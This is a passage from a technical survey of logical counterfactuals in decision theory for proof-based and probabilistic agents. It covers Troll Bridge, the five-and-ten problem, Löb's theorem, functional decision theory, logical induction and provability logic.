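4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10. So if PA proves Y, Y is true.
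5. PA can prove steps 1 to 4, so it proves □Y → Y. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Y.

The agent can now cross only if PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, it goes through the stream and gets 0.

The post's original proof did not spell out step 3, which one reader supplied. Another reader noticed that the proof applies Löb's theorem after assuming that the agent crosses. This is not valid in general, because deriving □Y → Y from an extra assumption does not prove □Y → Y itself. Including the crossing in Y, as above, avoids this problem.

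In this version, the result does not depend on the agent's default action, although a reader suggested that it does. PA proves A = stream → U = 0, so the search always ends before it reaches the last line. For agents whose default does affect the result, Demski would have the troll also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default.

Demski objects to the conditional the agent relies on, not to its decision to stay off the bridge. That decision makes sense for an agent that acts only on proofs, because the bridge's safety depends on PA being consistent, which the agent cannot prove. It would be reasonable for the agent to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but PA proves that the bridge would explode. The agent also reasons as though stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

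### A payoff that depends on consistency

An earlier program has the same structure without the story. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses it against the proposal that the length of proofs can identify the right counterfactuals. The agent can take a sure 5, or choose an action that pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise:

```
U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
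    return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    return 2
```

Doubling these payoffs and subtracting 10 gives those of Troll Bridge, with action 1 as crossing and action 2 as the stream. The agent is simpler because the sure 5 is obvious, so it only needs to check whether it can get 10. This also makes the proof shorter, and it can rely on the second incompleteness theorem. PA proves each of the following:

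1. A = 1 → □(A = 1 → U = 10), from the agent's code.
2. A = 1 → □(A = 1), because PA can verify that the search succeeded.
3. A = 1 → □(U = 10), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A = 1 → □¬□⊥, because U returns 10 only if PA is consistent.
5. A = 1 → □⊥, because PA can prove the second incompleteness theorem: if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.
6. A = 1 → U = 0, from line 5 and the text of U.

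PA does not prove that action 1 yields 10, because in a model where □⊥ holds, the agent's search succeeds, and it takes action 1 and receives 0. In all three examples, then, PA proves the biconditional "the agent takes the more promising action if and only if PA is inconsistent." Fallenstein's world program does not refer to consistency, but there too the agent takes action 1 only in models where □⊥ holds.

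### Reasoning backwards from the action

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the fault in the first line of this derivation, where PA derives from the assumption that the agent takes action 1 that the agent's search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this inference runs from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but according to the post, it is not what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent took action 1.

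Causal models have a standard way to avoid such inferences. To find out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, one sets it to that value, cuts its links to its own causes, and traces only the effects of the change. Turning a barometer's needle by hand, for example, does not change the weather. Applied to the program above, this method would set the agent's action to 1 and leave the proof search and the consistency of PA unchanged, so the payoff would be 10. According to the post, nobody yet had a good equivalent of this operation for logical statements. The post adds that even someone unsure of the intuitive answer should find it odd if a notion of counterfactuals implied the other answer with certainty.

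Soares and Fallenstein express a similar doubt about the proof-based agent they define. If a deterministic program returned something other than what it does return, some law of logic would have to fail, and they ask which law and how its failure would affect other statements. They do not find it obvious that the logical implications of A = a are the right way to answer this. In the three examples, the answer under provable implication is that PA would be inconsistent. Critics find this implausible, since the agent's choice between two actions seems to have no bearing on whether arithmetic is consistent.

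*Troll Bridge* compares the mistake to a common complaint about evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken it. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people inclined to smoke. Smoking itself is harmless, but it is evidence of the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency plays the role of the lesion, because it would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge. The agent doesn't cross because crossing would be evidence of inconsistency.

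In both theories, the agent adds the action to what it already knows and sees what follows, as it would with a new observation. This would explain the similarity. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that almost any theory of this kind will get Troll Bridge wrong. Once an agent has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, adding the premise that it crosses logically implies the explosion. No choice of axioms changes that step, so the critics conclude that a theory of counterfactuals must let the agent expect something other than what its premises imply.

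### Caution and stronger theories

Defenders of proof-based agents can reply that the agent has good reason to be careful. One reader of *Troll Bridge* gave a version of the agent's reasoning that sounds sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that its own theory is consistent. Only an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up. This justifies the agent's decision in Troll Bridge and in the choice between a sure 5 and an uncertain 10, where the reward depends directly on something that PA cannot prove.

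The same defence works for Fallenstein's world, with an extra step. In that world, "A = 1 → U = 10" means "if A = 1, then PA does not prove A ≠ 1". This is logically equivalent to □(A ≠ 1) → A ≠ 1, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. So whenever PA proves that action 1 yields 10, it also proves that the agent does not take action 1. No agent of any design could find a proof in PA that action 1 yields 10 and then take that action, so an agent that requires such a proof can get only 5.

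This defence justifies what the agent does but not the conditional it relies on. A cautious agent would treat the safety of the bridge as unknown, whereas PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. An agent that acts only on proofs would stay off the bridge in either case. But an agent that weighs probabilities might cross if the risk were small and the gain large, and would not cross if the loss were certain.

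Another reply is that PA is too weak for these problems. An agent that searches in PA+1 takes action 1 in Fallenstein's world, as shown above. It also crosses the bridge and turns down the sure 5, because PA+1 proves that PA is consistent and therefore that crossing yields 10. Fallenstein acknowledges that some problems were already known to require stronger theories. For worlds whose payoff provably depends only on the action, a theorem guarantees that some theory in the sequence is strong enough, but Fallenstein doubts that this world satisfies the condition.

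This resolves each example as stated. It is less convincing against the general pattern, because the troll is meant to punish faults in the agent's own reasoning. If the agent used PA+1, the troll would check the consistency of PA+1, and the agent would again refuse to cross. The stronger theory also doesn't answer the original complaint, which was about what would have happened if the agent that uses PA had crossed, not about a different agent that uses PA+1.

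### What the agent would have got

The remaining disagreement is about whether PA's conditionals are wrong at all. The critics say the agent would have received 10 if it had taken the action. No experiment with the agent can confirm this, because the agent never takes that action. Other programs that take it do receive 10, but they have different code, and PA proves different things about them. The critics' verdict therefore rests on an intuition about what "would" happen.

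A defender can question that intuition by taking the position of an observer. Suppose someone knows the agent's code and sees the agent step onto the bridge. The code allows this only if PA is inconsistent, so the observer should expect an explosion. In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, one participant argues from this that the agent reasons correctly about the kind of agent it is. Another accepts the inference for an observer but not for the agent, which has to consider what its action would cause, not what it would reveal. In that participant's view, the agent's behaviour depends on whether the theory is consistent, and not the other way round.

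However, a ban on inferring causes from actions would need some care. A reader imagines a bridge that is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross. This inference from the action back to the proof seems sensible. A reply in the same discussion is that the agent does not need it, because it can prove the bridge safe without referring to its own actions. The claim that the bridge is safe is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, so it is provable by Löb's theorem.

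Demski uses chess to explain why an agent should not assume its own incompetence when it considers a move. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by first moving her queen into danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence, so she rejects the move. She should have worked out where the move leads instead of judging it by what it would suggest about her.

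The other participant in this exchange was not persuaded. A player whose skill varies from day to day may be right to treat a reckless-looking move as a sign that she is playing badly, and to expect further mistakes. Demski conceded this, and agreed that the agent's reasoning makes sense if Troll Bridge is like this case. He still objected to circular versions, in which a move looks foolish only because the player expects to play badly after it, and she expects to play badly only because the move looks foolish. It is hard to settle whether Troll Bridge is circular in this way. The derivation of Y begins by supposing that PA proves Y, which looks circular. But the agent also has an independent reason to stay off the bridge, since it cannot prove that crossing is safe.

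Some defenders think the agent is right to treat the consistency of PA as depending on its action, a consequence that critics find absurd. These defenders consider a troll that punishes inconsistency unfair. According to *Troll Bridge*, how far the example counts against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on how unreasonable it is for an agent to think it controls whether PA proves a contradiction.

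*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers whether Troll Bridge is a fair problem by contrasting it with one in which the troll punishes every crossing that past successes do not justify. No agent could build up a record of successful crossings in that problem, so none can cross safely, and an agent that stays away makes no mistake. In Troll Bridge, however, there is a strong intuition that the agent could just cross safely.

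Even someone who shares this intuition can't just drop the chicken rule. Demski calls this a catch-22, because the rule leads to the proof about the troll, but without it the agent is vulnerable to spurious counterfactuals, which are much more common. One could treat Troll Bridge as too hard and accept that agents will fail it, or find another way to exclude spurious proofs, which might require a full account of logical counterfactuals. Demski could imagine siding with the defenders about agents that act only on proofs. He is much less willing to do so for agents that weigh probabilities, because they also refuse to cross, even when an explosion would barely reduce their utility.

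## Third view: counterfactuals need something other than provable implication

If PA's conditionals do not describe what would happen if the agent acted differently, the agent needs another method that does, even for actions that it is logically impossible for it to take. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein think a full decision theory needs a formal way to evaluate counterpossibles, and they knew of no satisfactory one. The earlier cases provide three tests for any proposed method: it should lead the agent to the $10 bill, take account of copies that nobody has pointed out, and not imply that the bridge would explode.

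### Setting the output of the agent's algorithm

Critics of provable implication recommend setting the agent's action and cutting the action's links to its causes. Causal decision theory does this in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, this leaves the copy's action unchanged, so the agent defects.

Soares and Fallenstein consider a "logical graph" that corrects this. It has an extra node for the output of the program that both players run, with an arrow to each player's action. The agent sets this node instead of its own action, which changes both actions, so it cooperates. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares call the link between the players subjunctive dependence. Two implementations of the same mathematical function give the same result for logical rather than causal reasons. Under their functional decision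 theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best outcome.

The method also gives the answer critics want in Troll Bridge, as long as the graph has no arrow from the agent's program to the consistency of PA.

But nobody knows how to derive the graph from a description of the world. This is hard even for causal decision theory, which needs the agent's action to be a single node, while an accurate description would contain transistors, perhaps spread over several machines. A logical graph also has to distinguish algorithms from the physical processes that run them.

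Finding every exact copy of the agent would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The graph must show that the opponent's action depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. In a graph that links only perfect copies, the opponent's action would be independent of the agent's, so the agent would defect.

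It is also unclear how a change to one node should spread to the others. An algorithm that refers to the agent's output clearly changes with it. But other algorithms may correlate with the agent's without mentioning it, and other agents may base their choices on an imperfect model of it. Deciding how much these should change requires knowing how one logical fact affects another, which is the original problem. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone who could solve that problem wouldn't need a graph, because the environment is an algorithm that contains the agent, and one could work out directly how the agent's output affects it. This is why they turned to proof search.

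A more recent post, *Operationalizing FDT*, tries to derive the graph from probabilities. Causal graphs record which variables become independent once others are known, so a reasoner that is uncertain about logical facts could partly recover a graph from its own uncertainty. This works only for facts it doesn't yet know, because a known fact no longer varies with anything. To include known facts, the reasoner would need to return to an earlier state of knowledge. Another option, which also works for known facts, is to count two facts as related if a proof of one helps in writing a proof of the other.

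The post also shows that setting a node is not enough. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only after predicting that the traveller will pay on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller knows the rescue has happened, so paying looks pointless. In a causal graph, an agent cannot already have observed the effects of its action, but here "I am in town" depends on the output of the traveller's algorithm. The traveller pays only if setting that output also involves forgetting everything that depends on it. The post's final procedure still relies on intuition to draw the graph, and several graphs can fit the same pattern of independence.

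### Real consequences and shorter proofs

Garrabrant proposed a test that needs no graph. He informally conjectured that if PA can prove p → q much more quickly than p → ¬q, then q really would be the case if p were. The test suits the five-and-ten problem because "A = 10 → U = 10" follows almost at once from the text of U, whereas a proof of "A = 10 → U = 0" has to involve the agent's own behavior. As before, the advantage disappears if U is hard to predict.

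The choice between a sure 5 and a payoff of 10 if PA is consistent is a counterexample even though its world program is short. PA proves that action 1 yields 0, and it has no proof at all that action 1 yields 10. One might reply that the conjecture should compare only proofs that exist. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers this with a version in which the agent searches only proofs up to some length n:

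1. PA still proves A = 1 → U = 0, and the length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of n.
2. Suppose there were a proof of A = 1 → U = 10 no longer than n. The agent would find it and take action 1.
3. The agent would then receive 10 according to that proof and 0 according to line 1. So if PA is consistent, any proof of A = 1 → U = 10 is longer than n.
4. There is such a proof. PA can run the agent's whole search, verify that A = 2, and derive the conditional from its false premise.

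Both conditionals now have proofs, and the conjecture selects the one that critics consider wrong. Even the intuitive answer is provable only through the spurious proof in line 4.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the idea by changing the premises. It gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, which approaches 1 if the statement's shortest proof is much shorter than its shortest disproof. The premises may contradict each other. In the example, they are that PA is consistent and that A = 1. U = 10 follows from these in a few steps, while a proof of U = 0 apparently has to include the second incompleteness theorem. U = 10 therefore gets the higher score, as the critics want. An update to the post reports that this version also fails, because of another counterexample.

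The scores are also less informative when the premises lead quickly to a contradiction, because every statement then has a fairly short proof and no score can come close to 0 or 1. We could use the method to learn a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since the theorem's proof is very long, but little about a supposition that is easy to refute. Mathematicians can reason from such suppositions. Before Russell's paradox was discovered, they reasoned mostly coherently from axioms for sets that lead to a contradiction within a few lines.

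*Counterfactual Induction* uses proof length to define a full system of values for statements in impossible worlds. It modifies logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A logical inductor treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader can exploit them indefinitely. In the modified version, a statement has a low value in an imagined world if adding it to that world's premises allows a much shorter proof of a contradiction.

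These values cannot always be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and every group of one, two or three events has a value of 1/2. The values of the four groups of three then add up to 2. Their probabilities would have to add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the groups, so a trader who bet on all four at these values would be certain to gain 1. The post therefore gives up some of the usual rules of probability, and it does not prove that its five conditions on the values can always hold together.

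Another proposal, *An approach to logical counterfactuals inspired by the Demski prior*, connects proof length with ordinary probability. Its probabilities come from sampling sentences one at a time and accepting them into a growing theory. If p and q are complicated and p → q has a simple proof, the theory will probably contain enough to prove p → q before q is sampled, so q is likely given p. The argument is informal, and p need not be likely given q.

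### Conditioning on an action

For an agent that weighs probabilities, the obvious way to evaluate an action is to ask how likely each payoff is given that it takes the action. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(U = u | A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a).

Conditioning on the action would also work in worlds with real randomness, where a search for proofs may find nothing. But standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that follows it and knows its own source code assigns probability 0 to each action it does not take. Provable implication gives too many answers about such an action, but conditioning gives none because its formula becomes 0/0.

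Limited reasoners may avoid the division by zero. As Soares and Fallenstein note, one can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing the program's output. The agent could then assign each of its actions a probability strictly between 0 and 1 until it decides. The probabilistic chicken rule ensures that the formula is defined by making the agent take any action that has probability 0.

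A well-defined estimate can still be badly wrong about an action's value. To put numbers on Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example, suppose an agent takes the $10 bill only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, which happens once in a million choices, and that a damaged agent then does $50 worth of harm. Taking the $10 bill has a probability of one in a million, so there is no division by zero. But the expected payoff given that action is 10 − 50 = −40, so the agent takes the $5 bill. The estimate remains accurate as a conditional expectation, because the agent still takes the $10 bill only when it is damaged.

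An agent that uses a logical inductor can make the same mistake without any hardware failure. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* constructs one that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and takes the $5 bill each time. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth and bets on the payoff of each bill, with each bet void unless the agent takes that bill. Its bets on the $5 bill are accurate, but it predicts far too low a payoff for the $10 bill, so the agent never takes the $10 bill and those bets are void. The trader therefore loses no money and can make the same bets in the next round.

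In the discussion of that post, a reader pointed out that a suitably modified logical inductor would solve this example, because the payoffs are easy to prove and the inductor would give proved statements a probability of 1. The example represents harder worlds, in which the agent must generalise from experience because it cannot prove what its actions lead to. Another participant defended the use of the rich trader as worst-case analysis, since the detailed behaviour of logical inductors is hard to predict.

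### Forcing the agent to explore

If an agent never takes an action, it never finds out that its estimate is wrong. One remedy is to make the agent choose each action at random with some small probability, called epsilon. *Troll Bridge* describes this as the last in a series of increasingly practical rules:

- take an action if PA proves that you do not take it;
- take an action if its probability is 0;
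- take an action if its probability is below epsilon;
- take an action at random with probability epsilon.

Random exploration makes the agent actually take each action from time to time, whereas the first rule ensures only that each action happens in some model of the agent's theory. In the repeated five-and-ten problem, exploration therefore settles some of the rich trader's bets about the $10 bill. The trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 bill in all but a small fraction of rounds.

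Exploration must be unpredictable to the agent. If the agent could tell when it was about to explore, it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Exploration can also be disastrous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an exploring agent with access to a button that destroys the world would eventually press it.

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from safe exploration, because exploration shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A theft that results from random exploration may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or regards it as an anomaly, but an applicant whose policy was to steal would not get the job.

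*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* turns this into a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent gets a small reward for taking the $10 bill and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5 bill. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it cannot foresee when the agent will explore. When the agent does explore, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes, so taking the $10 bill always pays slightly more. The agent learns to take the $10 bill, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent misses the larger reward. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it.

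### Troll Bridge for agents that weigh risks

Demski extends Troll Bridge to agents that use conditional probabilities. The agent in his main example follows the probabilistic chicken rule. When the rule doesn't apply, it takes the action with the higher expected utility and breaks ties in favor of the stream. Its probabilities are consistent with logic, so it gives probability 0 to anything that PA refutes. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let Y again be the statement "A = cross → U = −10".

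1. Suppose that PA proves Y. Unless crossing has probability 0, its expected utility is then −10, which is worse than 0 for the stream.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be because crossing has probability 0 and the chicken rule applies.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. So if PA proves Y, Y is true.
4. PA can prove steps 1 to 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves Y.

The agent is now certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it takes the stream, however small the loss from an explosion would be. If an explosion were worth −0.000001 and a safe crossing 10, an agent that assigned even a modest probability to its own consistency should cross, but this agent still refuses.

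The argument works even if the agent doesn't know every logical consequence of its beliefs, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random, which Demski counts as another dumb reason for crossing. Demski also says, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it discovers the argument and stops crossing.

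The result does not extend to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards without reasoning about proofs. A troll that punishes exploration can keep such an agent from learning to cross, but an agent that starts out optimistic enough crosses from the beginning and keeps being rewarded. The logical agent refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs are.

One could weaken the agent's respect for logic just enough to block the proof. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this unprincipled, because improving the agent's beliefs would then make its decisions worse. He prefers to give the agent counterfactual expectations that it does not calculate from conditional probabilities. The two should agree in real situations, because otherwise a bookmaker could get the agent to accept a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. But they may differ within a hypothetical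 argument.

This is enough to block the proof. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing is 10. Under the supposition that PA proves Y, its conditional expectation falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, so it crosses for a good reason and the troll leaves the bridge alone. Step 2 then fails, so Löb's theorem can't be applied. Since PA never actually proves Y, the conditional expectation can also stay at 10, and the two expectations agree. Demski had not constructed a rule that makes them agree in general without forcing them to agree inside the proof, and presented the proposal as a research programme.

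Probabilistic reasoning has helped more with the related problem of designing agents that preserve their own properties over time. Early work required agents to prove that their actions met certain criteria, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. It sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

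### Running the world with a different program

Slepnev's readers raised the simpler approach of replacing the agent with a constant and running the world program. This solves the five-and-ten problem immediately and also gets Troll Bridge right. With the constant "cross" in place of A, the world program checks whether PA proves a contradiction, finds that it does not, and returns 10, without any reasoning about why the agent would cross.

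Substitution's weak point is handling copies of the agent, as Nesov showed with a predictor that runs a differently written program B. To replace B as well as A, someone first has to prove that B always returns what A returns, which requires the kind of reasoning that substitution was supposed to avoid. A predictor that is right only 90 percent of the time may contain nothing equivalent to the agent that could be replaced.

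In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor considers a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Asking what would have happened had A returned Y describes an incoherent world, because A returns X. Taylor instead proposes that a robot taking action Y would have had different source code and would have seen that code instead of A. This imagined world contains no contradiction. The agent also doesn't need a chicken rule to guard against spurious proofs, because a proof that A returns X doesn't imply anything about a robot with different code.

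Taylor had previously held that there is no fact about what would have happened, only material conditionals that an agent can use while it is uncertain what it will do. Taylor regards this as essentially the approach of proof-based agents. Its drawback is that agents with different knowledge cannot agree on whether an action was good, because anyone who knows what the agent did finds every conditional about the alternatives trivially true.

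Different source code would need a different history, which might make the imagined world misleading. A participant in the discussion described an agent that has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine being a program that goes right despite this experience. Such programs may arise only in strange worlds where going right yields 100, and the agent would then go right. Taylor replied that it is stranger still to imagine that a program built to maximise its payoff goes right when left is obviously better.

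One could keep the change small by imagining the same code with a single exception for the present choice. Taylor calls many such exceptions "stupid" and concedes that a troll could punish them. The approach also needs a model of the world that already includes the effects of different policies. Taylor accepts that the approach is not yet a full theory, but considers it more promising than reasoning about incoherent worlds.

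### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

The standard philosophical theory of counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with impossible antecedents, doesn't help an agent choose an action. Williamson illustrates the theory in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* with whales, which are by nature mammals and presumably could not have been fish. Under the theory, it is true both that if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different, and that it would be exactly the same. An agent that used this theory would conclude that an action it cannot take leads to every payoff, just as it would under provable implication.

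Other theories distinguish true counterpossibles from false ones. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, describes three kinds:

- Similarity theories add impossible worlds to the possible ones and ask what holds in the impossible worlds most like ours.
- Grounding theories extend causal graphs with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise, much as the logical graph does.
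- Counterconventional theories change the interpretation of the words. To suppose that a contradiction is true, one imagines using "not" or "and" with a different meaning.

All three allow "if A = cross, the bridge holds" to be true and "if A = cross, the bridge explodes" to be false. None gives an agent a way to find this out, because each depends on a choice of similarity ordering, graph or interpretation. Kocurek doubts that one ordering or graph works for every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones work best for them in typical situations.

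In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions whether decision theory needs counterpossibles. In a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that he refereed, an agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from its real one. Schwarz asks why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given option. This supposition involves nothing impossible, since such agents could exist, even if they run different programs. Taylor's proposal is similar.

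Schwarz also sees three difficulties in supposing mathematical falsehoods. First, mathematicians who suppose a falsehood in a proof by contradiction accept everything that follows from it, including absurdities. An agent that did the same would have to conclude that the second box would contain a million dollars, nothing, and a round square. Second, an agent that stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes no longer has coherent probabilities. Third, a claim about a function is not limited to one event at one time, so if the agent supposes a different output for one problem, it is unclear whether the outputs for other problems stay the same.

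Kocurek answers the worry about coherence by separating the agent's language from the theorist's. In the agent's language, "p and not p" may be certain under the supposition, because "not" means something different under that supposition. The agent's probabilities can still obey the usual laws when the theorist describes them using the ordinary meanings.

Kocurek also agrees with Schwarz that most agents can do without counterpossibles. People do not know what algorithm they use to make decisions, so they can suppose that their algorithm, whatever it is, recommends a certain action. "Their algorithm" then refers to different algorithms in different imagined situations, so the supposition is not impossible. This works less well for an agent that is certain which program it runs and holds that program fixed in everything it imagines. Kocurek thinks it may be reasonable to assume that artificial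 agents with access to their own source code are like this. Proof-based agents have such access, so the problem remains for them unless they are willing, as Taylor suggests, to imagine having other code.

### Logics of belief without Löb's theorem

The misleading arguments in the five-and-ten problem and in Troll Bridge both use Löb's theorem, so one might try using a logic in which the theorem doesn't hold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) does this for knowledge and belief. Its logics use a box much like the one for provability, but it means "the agent believes". Löb's theorem holds for belief if the agent can form self-referential sentences and its beliefs satisfy the counterparts of D1, D2 and D3. The counterpart of D3 is positive introspection, which means that if the agent believes p, it believes that it believes p.

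The most common logic of belief includes positive introspection and requires that the agent never believe a contradiction. With self-reference, these requirements conflict for the same reason that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, an agent that believes it does not believe ⊥ must believe ⊥.

Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with the requirement that the agent believe p only if its beliefs leave open that it knows p. In the resulting logic, an agent can believe "if I believe p, then p" without believing p. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can therefore believe "if I believe I will take the $5 bill, I will take it" and still have no opinion about which bill it will take.

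A proof-based agent cannot adopt this remedy while it searches for proofs in PA, because PA satisfies D3. The remedy also does not prevent explosion. If the agent comes to believe for some other reason that it will not take the $10 bill, it still believes every conditional about what it would get by taking it.

Blocking Löb's theorem may also have a drawback, since programs that read each other's code can use the theorem to cooperate. Ahrenbach presents his logics as a complement to research on such programs. The logics are meant for agents that resemble people dealing with an external world, and he leaves open whether these agents would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

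## First dividing question: what counts as the best action

In Troll Bridge, the one-line program "return cross" gets 10 and the proof-based agent gets 0. Whether the agent made a mistake depends on whether we compare its result with what another program would have got in its place or with what the agent itself would have got by acting differently. The three views disagree partly because they differ on which comparison to use. In 2014 and 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues made that question precise by translating agents and worlds into a logic simple enough for a computer to work out what each agent does in each world.

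### Agents and worlds as formulas

The logic is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas are built from the usual connectives, the box, and letters that stand for sentences. Its axioms are the tautologies, D2, and Löb's theorem in the form □(□p → p) → □p. One may infer q from p and p → q, and □p from a theorem p.

Two results described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy make this small system useful. Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences. A program can also decide whether GL proves a given formula, which no program can do for PA.

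De Jongh and Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem in 1975. If every occurrence of p in a formula F(p) lies inside a box, then the self-referential definition p ↔ F(p) has a solution, meaning a formula B without p for which GL proves B ↔ F(B). Any two solutions are provably equivalent. Without the condition on boxes, there may be no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or many that are not equivalent, as with p ↔ p.

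To see how the translation works, take the five-and-ten problem and an agent that tries to get 10, checking the $5 bill first:

```
U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10": return 5
    if PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10": return 10
    return 5
```

Let a stand for "A = 10" and u for "U = 10".

1. The world's code gives u ↔ a.
2. The agent takes the $10 bill exactly when its first query fails and its second succeeds, so a ↔ (¬□(¬a → u) ∧ □(a → u)).
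3. Put a for u. The formula ¬a → a is equivalent to a, and a → a is a tautology, so line 2 reduces to a ↔ ¬□a.

The version in *From halting oracles to modal logic* checks the $10 bill first. Its definition reduces to a ↔ □(a → a), so PA proves that it takes the $10 bill. The solution of a ↔ ¬□a is less obvious, but one can compute it with the method in *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*. The method uses a sequence of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □p is true at a level if p is true at every lower level. GL proves a formula without letters exactly when it is true at every level.

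At level 0 there are no lower levels, so every formula of the form □φ is true. Hence □a is true and a is false. At every higher level, □a is false because a is false at level 0, so a is true. The formula ¬□⊥ is also false at level 0 and true at every higher level, so it is the solution. This agent takes the $10 bill if and only if PA is consistent.

The levels correspond to the cases in the earlier table for the 2011 agent. The formula □ⁿ⊥ is true only below level n, so level 0 is the case in which PA is inconsistent, level 1 the case in which PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and so on. None of these cases is real, because every theory in the sequence is consistent, but the higher levels still show what the agent actually does. As the level rises, each box can change its value only once, from true to false, and if no box changes between one level and the next, none changes later. So a formula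 without letters that contains n boxes keeps the same value from level n upwards, which is its value in the natural numbers.

Agents with more actions need one formula per action, and PA must prove that exactly one of these formulas is true. A world can run the agent, so the world's definition may mention the agent's action outside boxes. If the agent also ran the world, the two would loop forever, so the agent's definition may mention the world only inside boxes. Substituting the world's definition into the agent's therefore puts every mention of the agent's own action inside a box, and by the fixed-point theorem, every such agent has exactly one result in every such world.

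### Letting a program do the calculation

Barasz and colleagues checked their results on the Prisoner's Dilemma with a program that solves these definitions. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares extended the program to the best-outcome-first agent and tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. The program found that the agent takes its default action, whichever action that is. This contradicted a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard, so they rechecked the proof and found an error.

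For an agent that considers one-boxing first, the calculation runs as follows:

| Level | Agent takes | Second box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box | full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | both boxes | full | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | both boxes | empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | one box | empty | 0 |
| 4 and above | its default | empty | 0 or 1,000 |

Each row depends on the rows above it. For example, the conditional "one box leads to 1,000,000" holds at every level below 3, since the agent takes one box only at level 0 and gets that amount there. The agent therefore takes one box at level 3. But the second box is empty by then, because the agent took both boxes at levels 1 and 2, so the conditional fails from level 4 onwards. By that point every conditional the agent could use has failed at some level. If the agent's default is one box, it gets nothing, although the program "return 1" gets a million.

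### Fair problems

Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program X, some opponent cooperates with every program except X, so no program does best against every opponent. A useful standard has to exclude worlds that single out a program in this way.

Call a world with an open place for an agent a decision problem. A problem is fair, or "provably extensional", if GL proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. For two actions and two outcomes, let P(a) be the formula for "the agent gets the better outcome". The condition is then that GL proves

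(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

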